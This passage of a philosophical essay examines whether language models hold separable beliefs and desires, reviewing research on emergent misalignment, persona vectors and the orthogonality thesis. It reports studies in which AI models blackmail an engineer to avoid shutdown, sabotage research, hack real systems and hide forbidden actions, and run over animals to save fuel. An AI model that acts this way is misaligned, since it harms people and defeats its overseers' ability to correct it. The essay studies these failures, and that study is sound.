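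The direction depends heavily on what the model was told earlier, so it doesn't simply represent how good the outcome was. It did carry over from scores given as numbers to scores given in words. But when the researchers found it using announced outcomes and applied it to unannounced ones, it kept only 24% to 55% of its separation between good and bad outcomes, even though a message gave the score after the wind in both cases. In one model, they edited the record so that the earlier announcement gave the opposite outcome. One step after the wind, this reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes along the direction. Editing the report of where the agent had landed changed that difference by only 18%.

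Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used the direction when choosing its moves. Before maze training, announcing a bad outcome changed about 41% of its moves. Steering along the direction by a matching amount changed 3.8%, compared with at most 1% for random directions. But removing the direction only reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad announcements from 0.313 to 0.303 on their scale, so the model's normal choices did not depend much on the direction.

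After training on the maze, removing the direction at three layers shrank the difference between responses to good and bad announcements by 19%, compared with 2% before training. The direction also became much better at predicting the remaining reward. Reward seems to have given an existing evaluation a larger part in choosing actions, which brings that evaluation closer to a desire. But this evidence comes from a single training run. The wind was also unavoidable, so the experiment couldn't show whether the agent would have acted to escape a bad outcome.

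### Neurons that predict success

Some researchers use "value" for a quantity that sounds like a desire but is closer to a belief. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, define the value of a partly written answer as

V(*s*) = E[*r* | *s*]

where *s* is the text so far, and *r* is 1 if the finished answer turns out to be correct and 0 if it doesn't. This is the probability that the model will get the answer right.

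Xu and colleagues trained a probe to estimate this probability and then discarded the inputs that mattered least. The probe worked almost as well using under 1% of the neurons in a layer, which they call value neurons. Setting the most important 1% of neurons in a single layer to zero cut the share of a set of mathematics problems that a model solved from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Setting random neurons to zero made almost no difference. Removing value neurons from one layer also did little harm to the model's recall of facts.

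The definition of V fits a belief better than a desire to succeed, even though the model might seem to have stopped trying without the neurons. V behaves like a student's expectation of passing an exam. A student who expects to fail may want very badly to pass, and if she learns that the exam will be easy, her expectation should rise while her desire stays the same.

The experiment also makes the two hard to tell apart, because if an agent assigns a utility of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, its expected utility equals its probability of being correct. Researchers could separate them by instructing a model to give wrong answers. On easy questions, where the model can reliably avoid the right answer, a neuron that represents the chance of being correct should then be less active, while one that represents the chance of achieving the model's aim should stay active. But the second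 neuron would still represent only an estimate of success, and the aim itself might be represented elsewhere.

It is also unclear why the damage was so great. Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. Setting such neurons to zero could disrupt a calculation regardless of what they represent. At one layer, zeroing neurons chosen by a general measure of importance, with no reference to reward, also reduced the score, to 48.2%.

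### From judging to choosing

To find something closer to a desire, researchers have to connect a representation to what a model chooses. Ren and colleagues gave models a command for ending a conversation. The models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they said made them less happy, though this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others. They may have wanted those conversations to stop, but Williams points out that they may instead have learned which topics are inappropriate, in which case the same judgement could explain both the reported unhappiness and the decision to leave.

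*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) comes closer. The researchers offered models pairs of tasks, such as mathematics, coding or fiction, and calculated a utility for each task from the models' choices. They then trained a probe to predict these utilities from the activations at the end of each task's description. In Gemma-3-27B, steering along the probe's direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have turned down. The direction therefore affects the model's choices and doesn't only record its opinion of a task.

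Williams notes two reasons for caution. Steering had no such effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and ablating the direction left Gemma's ordinary choices essentially unchanged. So the direction is at most one part of what determines the model's choices. Li and colleagues found the same pattern before maze training. Choosing a task is also a small thing compared with working towards an outcome, and the models tested by Zhou and Ackerman worked no harder for outcomes they had ranked highly.

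The experiment still concerns desire more directly than the valence–assent axis or the moral direction does. A model can judge one task worthwhile but choose another. If researchers found one direction that changed only the judgement and another that changed only the choice, they would have separated judging a task good from wanting to do it.

### One content, two points of view

Someone can believe that a cup is blue or want it to be blue, and Chalmers's thought log would have to distinguish these attitudes.

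Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied a related problem. Their prompts stated, for example, that Anna believes a cup is blue but that in reality it is red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. Steele and colleagues wanted to know how the models keep the two colours apart. ("Value" in their title means an attribute such as a colour, and has nothing to do with goodness.)

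The researchers searched for small sets of directions that controlled the answer when copied from one run into another. One set, which they call a slot, was at the word for the colour and determined which colour the model gave. Directions found by changing what Anna believed worked almost as well for changing what was real, with 87% to 95% of their usual effect on average in three models, so the slot was not specific to beliefs.

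A second set of activations, at the end of the question, determined whose point of view the model used. Steele and colleagues copied these activations from a run about a different object in a different colour. This could switch the model's answer from the real colour to Anna's. The colour from the other run never appeared, so the activations carried the point of view without the content. They call this part of the activations a router, and they found one for beliefs and another for reality.

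Ablation confirmed that the models relied on the routers. In one model, removing the router for beliefs reduced accuracy on questions about what Anna thought from 95.6% to zero, whereas removing a random set of directions had almost no effect.

Anyone who looked only at the slot would have concluded that the models do not distinguish belief from reality. Researchers studying truth and goodness could make a similar mistake, because a network that uses the same direction for two kinds of judgement in one place may still distinguish them elsewhere. A probe could also decode the point of view perfectly from the word for the colour, even though the slot there did not control it.

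Steele and colleagues studied the beliefs of characters in very short texts, not the models' own beliefs, and they did not test desires. A natural next step would be to test a prompt in which Anna *wants* the cup to be blue. If the model used a separate router for wants, that would mean it treats believing and wanting as different attitudes to the same content. But *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) reports that models handle false beliefs with a general mechanism for tracking departures from reality, and it found no mechanism specific to belief. If that mechanism also handles Anna's wishes, it would distinguish them from the facts but not from her false beliefs.

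## Can training change a model's values without changing its beliefs?

To predict text that people wrote, a language model needs information about what the people in the text know and want. For example, learning that misers want money helps it predict that a miser in a novel will count his coins. In pretraining, this is a fact about misers like any other. A model can learn it without wanting money, just as a historian can learn that Napoleon wanted to invade Russia without sharing that desire.

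Post-training then makes one character the usual speaker. Engineers train the model on conversations in which an assistant is helpful and honest, and the model becomes much more likely to produce that assistant than a miser. Researchers call such a character, with its own apparent beliefs and values, a persona. Because the model already has a lot of information about helpful and honest people, training has to get it to use that information whenever the assistant speaks, rather than build the assistant's values from nothing.

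If that were all that happened, post-training would change what the model pursues without changing what it knows about misers, nurses or anything else, as the learning test requires. The experimental results are less clear-cut.

### From bad code to bad character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each followed by an answer whose code had a security flaw. The trained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes advocated enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

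Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, mathematics and science. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on good advice did not become misaligned.

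In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four open models. They trained the models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked each model eight open-ended questions, thirty times each. Another model graded the replies, and a reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for coherence.

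| Model | Trained on bad medical answers | Trained on bad legal answers | Trained on bad security answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

Copies trained on good answers in the same fields gave at most one misaligned reply in 240.

Training models on one kind of bad conduct brought out many others, so a model's values are entangled with one another. It doesn't follow that they are entangled with its beliefs. A mechanic with false beliefs about brakes would give bad advice about brakes, but those beliefs would give him no reason to recommend robbing a bank. So the models trained on bad advice probably changed in some way other than acquiring false beliefs about cars.

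Retraining can also remove misalignment quickly, which supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained on insecure code and retrained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its replies were misaligned. When they instead used the same amount of training on correct health advice, 0.5% were. So few examples could hardly teach a model secure programming from scratch, so it must have kept most of what it knew. However, the copy retrained on health advice kept writing insecure code more often than the copy retrained on secure code, even after it had stopped giving malicious replies.

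### What a false answer teaches

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest why wrong answers about cars would change a model's character instead of its beliefs about cars, though they were discussing a different experiment. They gave models from Anthropic the same new information either as documents or as an assistant's answers to questions, and the models recalled it better from the documents. They point out that an assistant's answer could teach a model that the information is true, but could also teach it that the assistant makes things up.

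A small calculation shows when each lesson should win, if we treat training as a kind of inference. Suppose a model gives some claim about brakes one chance in 1,000 of being true, and that one speaker in 100 always gives wrong answers while the rest are always right. The model then has to account for a speaker who asserts the claim:

claim true, speaker reliable: 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099

claim false, speaker unreliable: 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999

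The second explanation is about ten times as likely, so the answer should mostly change what the model expects of the speaker. If the model had instead given the claim a probability of 0.5, the figures for the two explanations would be 0.495 and 0.005, and it should conclude that the claim is true and keep its opinion of the speaker.

Real training adjusts weights and doesn't carry out this calculation, but Wang and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. A model may learn many personas in pretraining, including bad ones. A bad persona makes bad answers more probable, so when the model is trained on bad answers, strengthening that persona lowers the loss. This also makes the persona's other behaviour more likely.

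On this account, training a model on falsehoods can change its values, and should do so mainly when the model already has the correct beliefs. The evidence only partly supports this. False answers in mathematics and science caused about as much misalignment as bad advice about health or money, even though a wrong sum does little harm. But subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which should be easier for a model to recognise. The grading may be partly responsible, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical replies, which the graders counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. A better test would teach the same falsehood once in an encyclopedia article and once as an assistant's answer, then compare the effects on the model's behaviour.

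### Directions for characters

Wang and colleagues also looked for the personas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a list, in this case of 2.1 million. They picked out 1,000 directions that became more active after training on bad answers, steered the model along each, and found ten that had an especially strong influence on misalignment.

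The strongest of the ten directions was named the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned replies, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such replies. It was noticeably more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still passed the behavioural tests. Several of the other nine directions related to sarcasm.

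Reinforcement learning gave similar results. When the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy". A reward is a single number, with much less information than a written example, so the model could probably already play the character before this training.

Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make its factual answers less accurate, which is the kind of result the intervention test requires. Steering it along a sarcasm direction did increase factual errors, but these may not reflect a change in belief, because a sarcastic speaker can say that the Moon is made of cheese without believing it.

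Vetter and colleagues found such directions in all four of their models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering along a single direction produced misaligned replies 62% of the time, far more often than after any of their training, though the replies sometimes included a note that the cruel plans were hypothetical. Random directions from the same pool almost never had this effect. However, the directions that steered best were not the ones that training had changed most, so steering along a direction can cause bad behaviour even if training did not work by changing that direction.

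Researchers have begun to use directions of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)*, a textbook, describes "persona vectors", which software can extract using only a written description of a trait. Engineers can subtract a vector to suppress an unwanted trait, or measure training examples along it to find the ones likely to shift a model's character.

A rival explanation of emergent misalignment is that any new training partly overwrites a model's safety training, so that it slips back towards its behaviour after pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models with the pretrained model question by question, and found that their harmlessness scores correlated at only about 0.3. The researchers also trained models on human-written answers from a chemistry site. The most downvoted answers caused broad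 misalignment, and the most upvoted ones caused some too. Forgetting seems to explain the effect of the upvoted answers better, since good chemistry answers don't suggest that the model should play a villainous character. But forgetting can't explain all emergent misalignment, because Wang and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and so had little of this kind to forget, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version.

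### Learning about villains, and learning about oneself

If personas come from pretraining, models must have learned them from some of the text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated their harmful directions, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Training models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned. But training did change the models' behaviour when a language model first turned the same material into questions and answers.

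A Humean applying the learning test would expect this. A model can learn about tyrants from a story without becoming one, whereas the questions and answers present the same content as the assistant's own words. Vetter and colleagues note that what matters may instead be that a language model produced the wording. The chemistry experiment is some evidence against this, since people wrote those answers.

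The result is quite different when the documents are about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on text with different amounts of discussion of AI systems. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

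Kutasov and colleagues obtained a similar result with Claude, Anthropic's model. Their main test is a fictional dilemma in which an AI reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down. It also learns that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The researchers trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on invented documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave. Then they gave the models some ordinary training in conversation. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less.

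Taken at face value, this result fails the learning test. A document stating that Claude prefers honesty is a description, so it should change only beliefs, but here it also changed conduct.

A Humean can reply that only beliefs changed. An actor who reads a new biography of Lincoln may play him differently, although all he wants is still to play Lincoln well. Similarly, a model with a standing tendency to speak as Claude would may have learned more about Claude. Its final goal would be the same, and only its beliefs about how to achieve that goal would have changed.

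If this reply is right, the model should behave differently when it plays someone else. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character. Kutasov and colleagues think that, outside that character, the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction.

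However, if everything the assistant seems to value is really a belief about a character, the model's only desire of its own is to play that character, and there is little independent evidence for that desire. The tendency to continue text in character might be just a habit left over from training, and a habit that never involves adapting means to an end barely counts as a desire under Ward's condition.

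Whichever description is right, the failure is limited to one unusual subject, AI assistants. Documents about tyrants or the height of the Eiffel Tower describe the world to a model, but documents about AI assistants also describe the speaker whose words it will have to produce. A sentence about AI assistants can therefore serve as both evidence and an instruction, rather like Millikan's grocery list.

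### The same knowledge in different service

A capable chatbot can argue as an astronomer and then as someone who thinks the Earth is flat. Both roles require much the same information, since the flat-earther has to explain away the astronomer's point that ships disappear hull first over the horizon. Role-play is therefore fairly strong evidence that a network can use one body of knowledge for opposed purposes. It is weaker evidence that the network has desires separate from its beliefs, because the prompt supplies the purpose and the network may only be predicting what such a person would say.

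Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to change values more directly in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. They looked for directions in a model's activations that represent ten basic human values, such as tradition, security and achievement. Their first direction for "security" mostly picked up words like "digital" and "financial", which were common in their examples of security and rare in the others. They then rewrote the examples in pairs that differed as little as possible except in the value. Steering along the new directions changed which values the model's answers favoured. When asked whether to celebrate traditional holidays, the original model listed pros and cons, while the steered model praised the holidays' joy and connection.

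The steering did not reduce the model's general performance, but the method includes a separate classifier that turns the steering on only when a question concerns the chosen value. The classifier should keep the steering off for a chemistry question, so the model should answer it as well as before. A stricter test of separability would keep the steering on during the chemistry questions.

Training can produce the same combination without a gate. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented ways of post-training a model to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the faults and largely preserved general capability. They also worked in long test conversations and on models more than four times as large. This shows that training can change conduct without much loss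 of knowledge, but not that ordinary training usually does, because the agents were looking for methods that preserved capability.

A further difficulty is that a model can fail a knowledge test on questions it is able to answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. If they had tested the model only with the added sentence, it would have seemed to know nothing about the subject.

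They traced the fall in accuracy to the model's attention, the process by which it draws on earlier parts of the text. Features that detect harm interacted with a feature for refusal, and together they reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. So the model still had the knowledge, but something closer to a value had prevented the model from using it.

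A model that scores as well on knowledge tests after training as it did before has therefore probably kept its knowledge, but a lower score could mean either that it lost the knowledge or that it just stopped giving it out.

### How far good training spreads

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour spreads from one field to many, as emergent misalignment does. They wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, humility about what one knows, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. In some, for example, a model has to admit uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one that had received the same amount of training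 without it.

The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests, which covered areas such as deception, cheating on tasks and harmful advice. Training on health conversations alone improved the model's behaviour in other fields. When the researchers instead left out all conversations about health and science, the model still improved on health tests graded by criteria that doctors had written.

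That last result is relevant to the learning test because conversations without any medicine can hardly have taught the model medical facts. It probably learned to make better use of facts it already had, for instance by being more open about its doubts. But some of the traits lie on the border between belief and desire. Training for humility may make a model less confident or only make it express less confidence, and scores for good behaviour don't distinguish the two.

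Anthropic's experience has been more mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that Claude and other AI systems had used hacking techniques against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The two reports are compatible because a model can improve on 44 tests and still behave badly in situations unlike any of them. The number of tests improved also doesn't measure how large the improvements were.

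How far the effects of training spread also depends on the training data. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of example conversations, then compared how often they misbehaved in three dilemmas: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
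| An AI refuses temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last set worked as well as a set 28 times its size. Its situations were much less like the test, because the user was the one facing temptation. The model trained on it also did better in a broader behavioural audit. Training on dilemmas that closely resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve the model's behaviour in audits it had not trained for.

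The calculation about brakes suggests why. An assistant that refuses to blackmail an engineer may be honest, but it may also be timid or may not have noticed the opportunity. Because the refusal fits so many characters, training on it does little to favour any one of them. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong fits far fewer characters. Few helpful characters would hand over code with a hidden flaw without comment, which may be why the effects of bad examples spread so easily. Kutasov and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why training on reasons succeeds, but they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

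### Whose beliefs, and whose desires?

The astronomer and the flat-earther each have their own desires, but the flat-earther also has his own false beliefs, so we can't assign the beliefs to the network and only the desires to the personas. Switching from one persona to another usually changes beliefs and values together. In human writing, people who think the Earth is flat often distrust scientists, so a model that speaks as one of them is likely to express that distrust too. This link between belief and attitude is a strong tendency that a sufficiently specific prompt can override. For example, if a user asks for a flat-earther who admires scientists, a capable model will produce one.

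One could also attribute all beliefs and desires to the personas. The network would then resemble an actor playing Macbeth, who knows how the play ends and does not want to be king. But an actor has beliefs and desires of his own, and it is unclear what would correspond to these in a network. The network must at least contain the information that all its personas draw on. There is less reason to think that it has desires apart from theirs, although the functional welfare axis, which is present before post-training, may be an exception.

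If trained-in values were just another role, a network should express them the same way it expresses values a user asks it to adopt. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* using more than 26,000 real user questions. For each value, they found one direction from answers the models gave without special instructions and another from answers given under instructions such as to value excitement and novelty. The two directions overlapped, and steering along either made the models express the value.

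The part specific to instructed values made the models more obedient in general, even when translating or responding to attempts to get around their safety training. The part specific to trained-in values made their answers more varied and was active in a wider range of situations. So adopting a value on request seems to be partly obedience, more so than expressing a trained-in value is. By Ward's condition, the trained-in values are better candidates for desires because they are less tied to one kind of situation, but the two kinds overlap so much that it is hard to say only one is genuine.

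The difference may be one of degree. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a persona can be more or less deeply entrenched in a model. Prompts to adopt harmful personas did less damage to their model trained on beneficial traits than to a comparison model. Prompts asking for better health answers helped both models equally, so the training had not just made the model ignore instructions. The model trained on beneficial traits also resisted later training on bad medical advice. Its medical answers got somewhat worse, but its behaviour in other fields declined far less than that of a second comparison model. That second model had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits.

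If a persona were so entrenched that no prompt or conversation could displace it, there would be little point in distinguishing its desires from the network's. Claude's persona was not that entrenched when Kutasov and colleagues tested it. They phrased some questions as "what do you think" and others as "what does Claude think", and the answers differed. Further training on answers that followed the constitution did not eliminate the difference, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

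## If beliefs and desires are entangled, does orthogonality fail?

Text about admirable AIs can change how a language model behaves, so its values can change as its knowledge grows. Whether this counts against the orthogonality thesis depends on which of at least three claims people mean by the name. The possibility claim, Yudkowsky's weak orthogonality, is that agents of any intelligence could have any goal. The no-extra-difficulty claim, his strong orthogonality, is that a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. The training claim is that real systems will end up with goals that have little to do with what they know.

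*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend the possibility claim and then write as if they had established the training claim, and that this makes hostile AI seem more likely than it is.

### Entangled agents can have any goal

An agent that stores only Q-values for food has no separate goal that an engineer could remove and replace. But its designers could have rewarded it for finding water instead, which would have produced an equally entangled agent that looked for water. Entanglement makes a particular agent's goal harder to change, but it does not limit which goals other agents could have, so it does not refute the possibility claim.

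In 2012, Bostrom described several ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh those beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent but never acquire the beliefs, perhaps because it lacks some faculty for grasping moral facts. Or someone might build an alien mind that pursues a given goal even though nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire. A neural network that failed every test of separability could be a mind of this last kind.

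*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths are self-motivating, they would rule out much of the range of agents that Bostrom thinks possible. That seems right if this motivation always outweighs other desires. An agent clever enough to master physics and economics could hardly avoid considering whether suffering is bad, so it is unlikely to lack the relevant moral beliefs. If other desires can outweigh moral beliefs, those beliefs must motivate rather weakly.

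The objection to orthogonality works only if some moral truths would motivate any mind that understood them. Entanglement in trained networks is not evidence that such truths exist. Suppose that representing an act as cruel makes a network less likely to do it. The network learned that connection in training, and different training could have produced the opposite one.

### What it costs to give a machine a different goal

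If the no-extra-difficulty claim is true, the shortest program for an intelligent agent with a certain goal should be about as long as a program for the intelligence plus a description of the goal. If beliefs and desires are entangled, the lengths may not simply add up. A system that already models people has most of the concepts it needs for a goal about their welfare, but MuZero might have to learn to represent background colour before it could pursue blue backgrounds.

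However, defenders of strong orthogonality usually have in mind a designer who understands intelligence well enough to build a mind from scratch. That designer could choose a planner with a separate reward function, which would make the goal easy to replace. So the difficulty of changing goals in today's networks counts against strong orthogonality only if designs that keep goals separate are impossible, or much worse, at high levels of intelligence. A few goals would be awkward in any design because they include a belief. For example, an agent that had to make paperclips while believing that 4 is prime would need some way to stop its arithmetic from interfering with that belief.

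The training claim is harder to defend. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. That is still true of programs that learn a game from its score. It seems less true of language models, because pretraining on human text gives them characters with human-like values, and engineers who wanted a chatbot that cared only about sand would have to train it further. Bostrom did list inheritance from a human template as one way to predict a machine's motives, though he was thinking of copies of human brains.

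### Values that change without converging

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has proposed a position between orthogonality and the view that all agents' goals converge as they become more intelligent. Her obliqueness thesis rejects strong orthogonality, holding that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that intelligence does not affect. In her view, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but different agents can still end up with different ones. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* cites the thesis in support of a more radical view.

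One of Taylor's several arguments is based on Ruth and Helen, who make the same choices because the differences in their probabilities and utilities offset each other. This limits what behaviour can reveal, but each woman's beliefs could still be separate from her desires.

Another argument starts from the limits of computation. In a complicated world no agent can calculate the expected utility of every action, so a weak agent will often have inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a parrot would pay a little for each swap and end up with the parrot she started with. A more intelligent agent should notice this and become more consistent. This connects intelligence with the consistency of an agent's preferences more strongly than with their content, since a consistent agent could either protect parrots or hunt them.

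Taylor's next argument concerns logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A growing number of programs bet on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets it can, and the market prices serve as probabilities. The probability of a provable statement approaches 1. A statement that the prover can never settle may end up with almost any probability, but the algorithm keeps adjusting that probability to fit those of other statements. If some of the statements were about utility, the algorithm's estimates of what is valuable would also change as it ran.

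Whether that is a change of goal depends on how "utility" gets its meaning. Suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips if the trillionth digit of pi is even and staples if it is odd. Once it has calculated the digit, it may switch entirely from one product to the other, but its final goal has not changed. The argument works better for a goal with no exact definition, such as doing good, because further thought may partly determine what the goal is.

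A similar problem can arise when an agent changes its ontology, its account of what kinds of things exist. People went on wanting water after they learned it was H₂O, because the new concept fitted the old one almost perfectly. But suppose someone whose main aim is to protect people's souls comes to believe that souls don't exist. He might start to care about people's minds instead, or he might give up the aim altogether, and his original aim doesn't settle which he should do. A paperclip maximiser would face a milder version of this problem in deciding which pieces of bent metal counted as paperclips.

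I think this is Taylor's most damaging argument against strong orthogonality, because the agent's goal has to change when its picture of the world does.

The size of the change varies from goal to goal, though, and may be almost zero for some very simple goals. For example, a goal defined by a number in the machine's own memory would need hardly any translation.

Taylor also argues that intelligent agents notice connections between their values and adjust those values to fit together. Her examples include people who are too cautious about bets. To illustrate, suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of winning £110 or losing £100, however rich or poor she was. If she maximises expected utility, and refuses only because each extra pound is worth less to her than the one before, then the worth of a further pound must fall by at least an eleventh with every £210 she gains. No gain, however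 large, could then be worth more to her than 210 × 11 = 2,310 times what a pound is worth to her now. Losing £1,680 would be a loss of more than 2,400 times that worth. She would therefore have to refuse an even chance of losing £1,680 or winning any amount at all.

An intelligent agent that noticed this would probably want to change something. It could accept the small bet, refuse the enormous prize, or stop maximising expected utility, but the calculation does not determine which. Some agents might not change at all, because finding out that a preference is arbitrary changes what an agent wants only if it already dislikes having arbitrary preferences. Parfit's man, for example, could agree that Tuesday is just a name and still not mind pain on future Tuesdays.

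Wei Dai replied to Taylor that AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend, seems as important as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values. This seems right, since the obliqueness thesis denies that they will. Dai also pointed out that people working on alignment had recognised similar complications early on. Yudkowsky, for example, had proposed giving a machine the goal of doing what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

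### Does intelligence need human values?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that a machine with separate knowledge and values could not cope with the real world. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰ (roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸) possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could list them all and calculate the utility of each. Heylighen connects this with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences are relevant to a decision.

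He thinks animals avoid the problem because they evolved to notice what could feed or harm them and to ignore most other things. Language models avoid it by considering only plausible continuations of a text, and they learned what is plausible from human writing, which was guided by the writers' values. He argues that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

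Heylighen is right that an intelligent system must ignore most possibilities, but it does not need human values to do so. MuZero cannot search every possible chess game, so it searches mainly among moves favoured by its own policy, which it learned from the results of games. If engineers rewarded it for losing, it would learn to consider different moves. Its knowledge and values would be entangled in either case, but the engineers would still have chosen the goal.

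The argument is stronger for language models because they learn from human text. One of Heylighen's examples is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is", which a model will almost certainly complete with a condemnation. But if the speaker is a villain in a novel, a different ending becomes much more likely. Training can also make a model speak as a villain by default, apparently without removing much of what it knows, as emergent misalignment shows.

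Heylighen himself accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with. He expects developers to prevent this with guardrails, safeguards that teach a model to reject unethical actions. That may work, but if models need guardrails against blackmail, learning from human text was not enough to rule it out.

*HarvestBench* (2026) tested whether models controlling vehicles would run over animals to save fuel. Nine models made a total of 7,201 decisions. All consistently avoided rocks, so they understood the controls and the consequences. When the researchers removed references to moral behaviour from the prompt, the models almost always ran over the animals. They also hit wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests to the researchers that the models cared more about protecting property than about the animals. Models that have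 read a great deal about cruelty can evidently ignore it when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Later training can also weaken values that a model has learned from text. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents to teach it compassion for animals. Ordinary helpfulness training then eroded this compassion, whereas training on code did not. The study tested only one base model and one set of documents, but the result is evidence against the idea that a model's values are a fixed part of its knowledge.

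### Would competition change a simple goal?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that no argument would convince every mind. It disputes the expectation that a machine able to reflect on and improve itself would keep pursuing a simple goal left over from training.

The essay argues that this devotion would put the machine at a disadvantage. The machine would have to keep translating between its improving knowledge of physics and the human idea of a paperclip, and resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, all while competing with agents that pursued intelligence and power directly. Over time, the agents that valued intelligence for its own sake should win. The essay compares this with human history, in which drives for status and exploration that evolved in small groups eventually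 produced rockets and abstract mathematics.

How much this matters depends on the size of the disadvantage. Suppose one agent doubles its resources every year, while a paperclip maximiser doubles its own every 1.01 years. After a century, the faster agent has grown by a factor of about 10³⁰ but has only about twice as much as the maximiser. After a thousand years of unlimited growth, it would have about 950 times as much. A small disadvantage would therefore be decisive only if the competition went on for a very long time.

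It is also unclear why only the paperclip maximiser should be at a disadvantage. An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would have to decide what counted as intelligence as its ideas changed, and it might waste effort on kinds of thinking that gave it no advantage. A paperclip maximiser could treat intelligence purely as a means and put off making paperclips until it was secure. The essay responds that this arrangement might not last once the agent began to reflect on its goals, but it offers little evidence for this.

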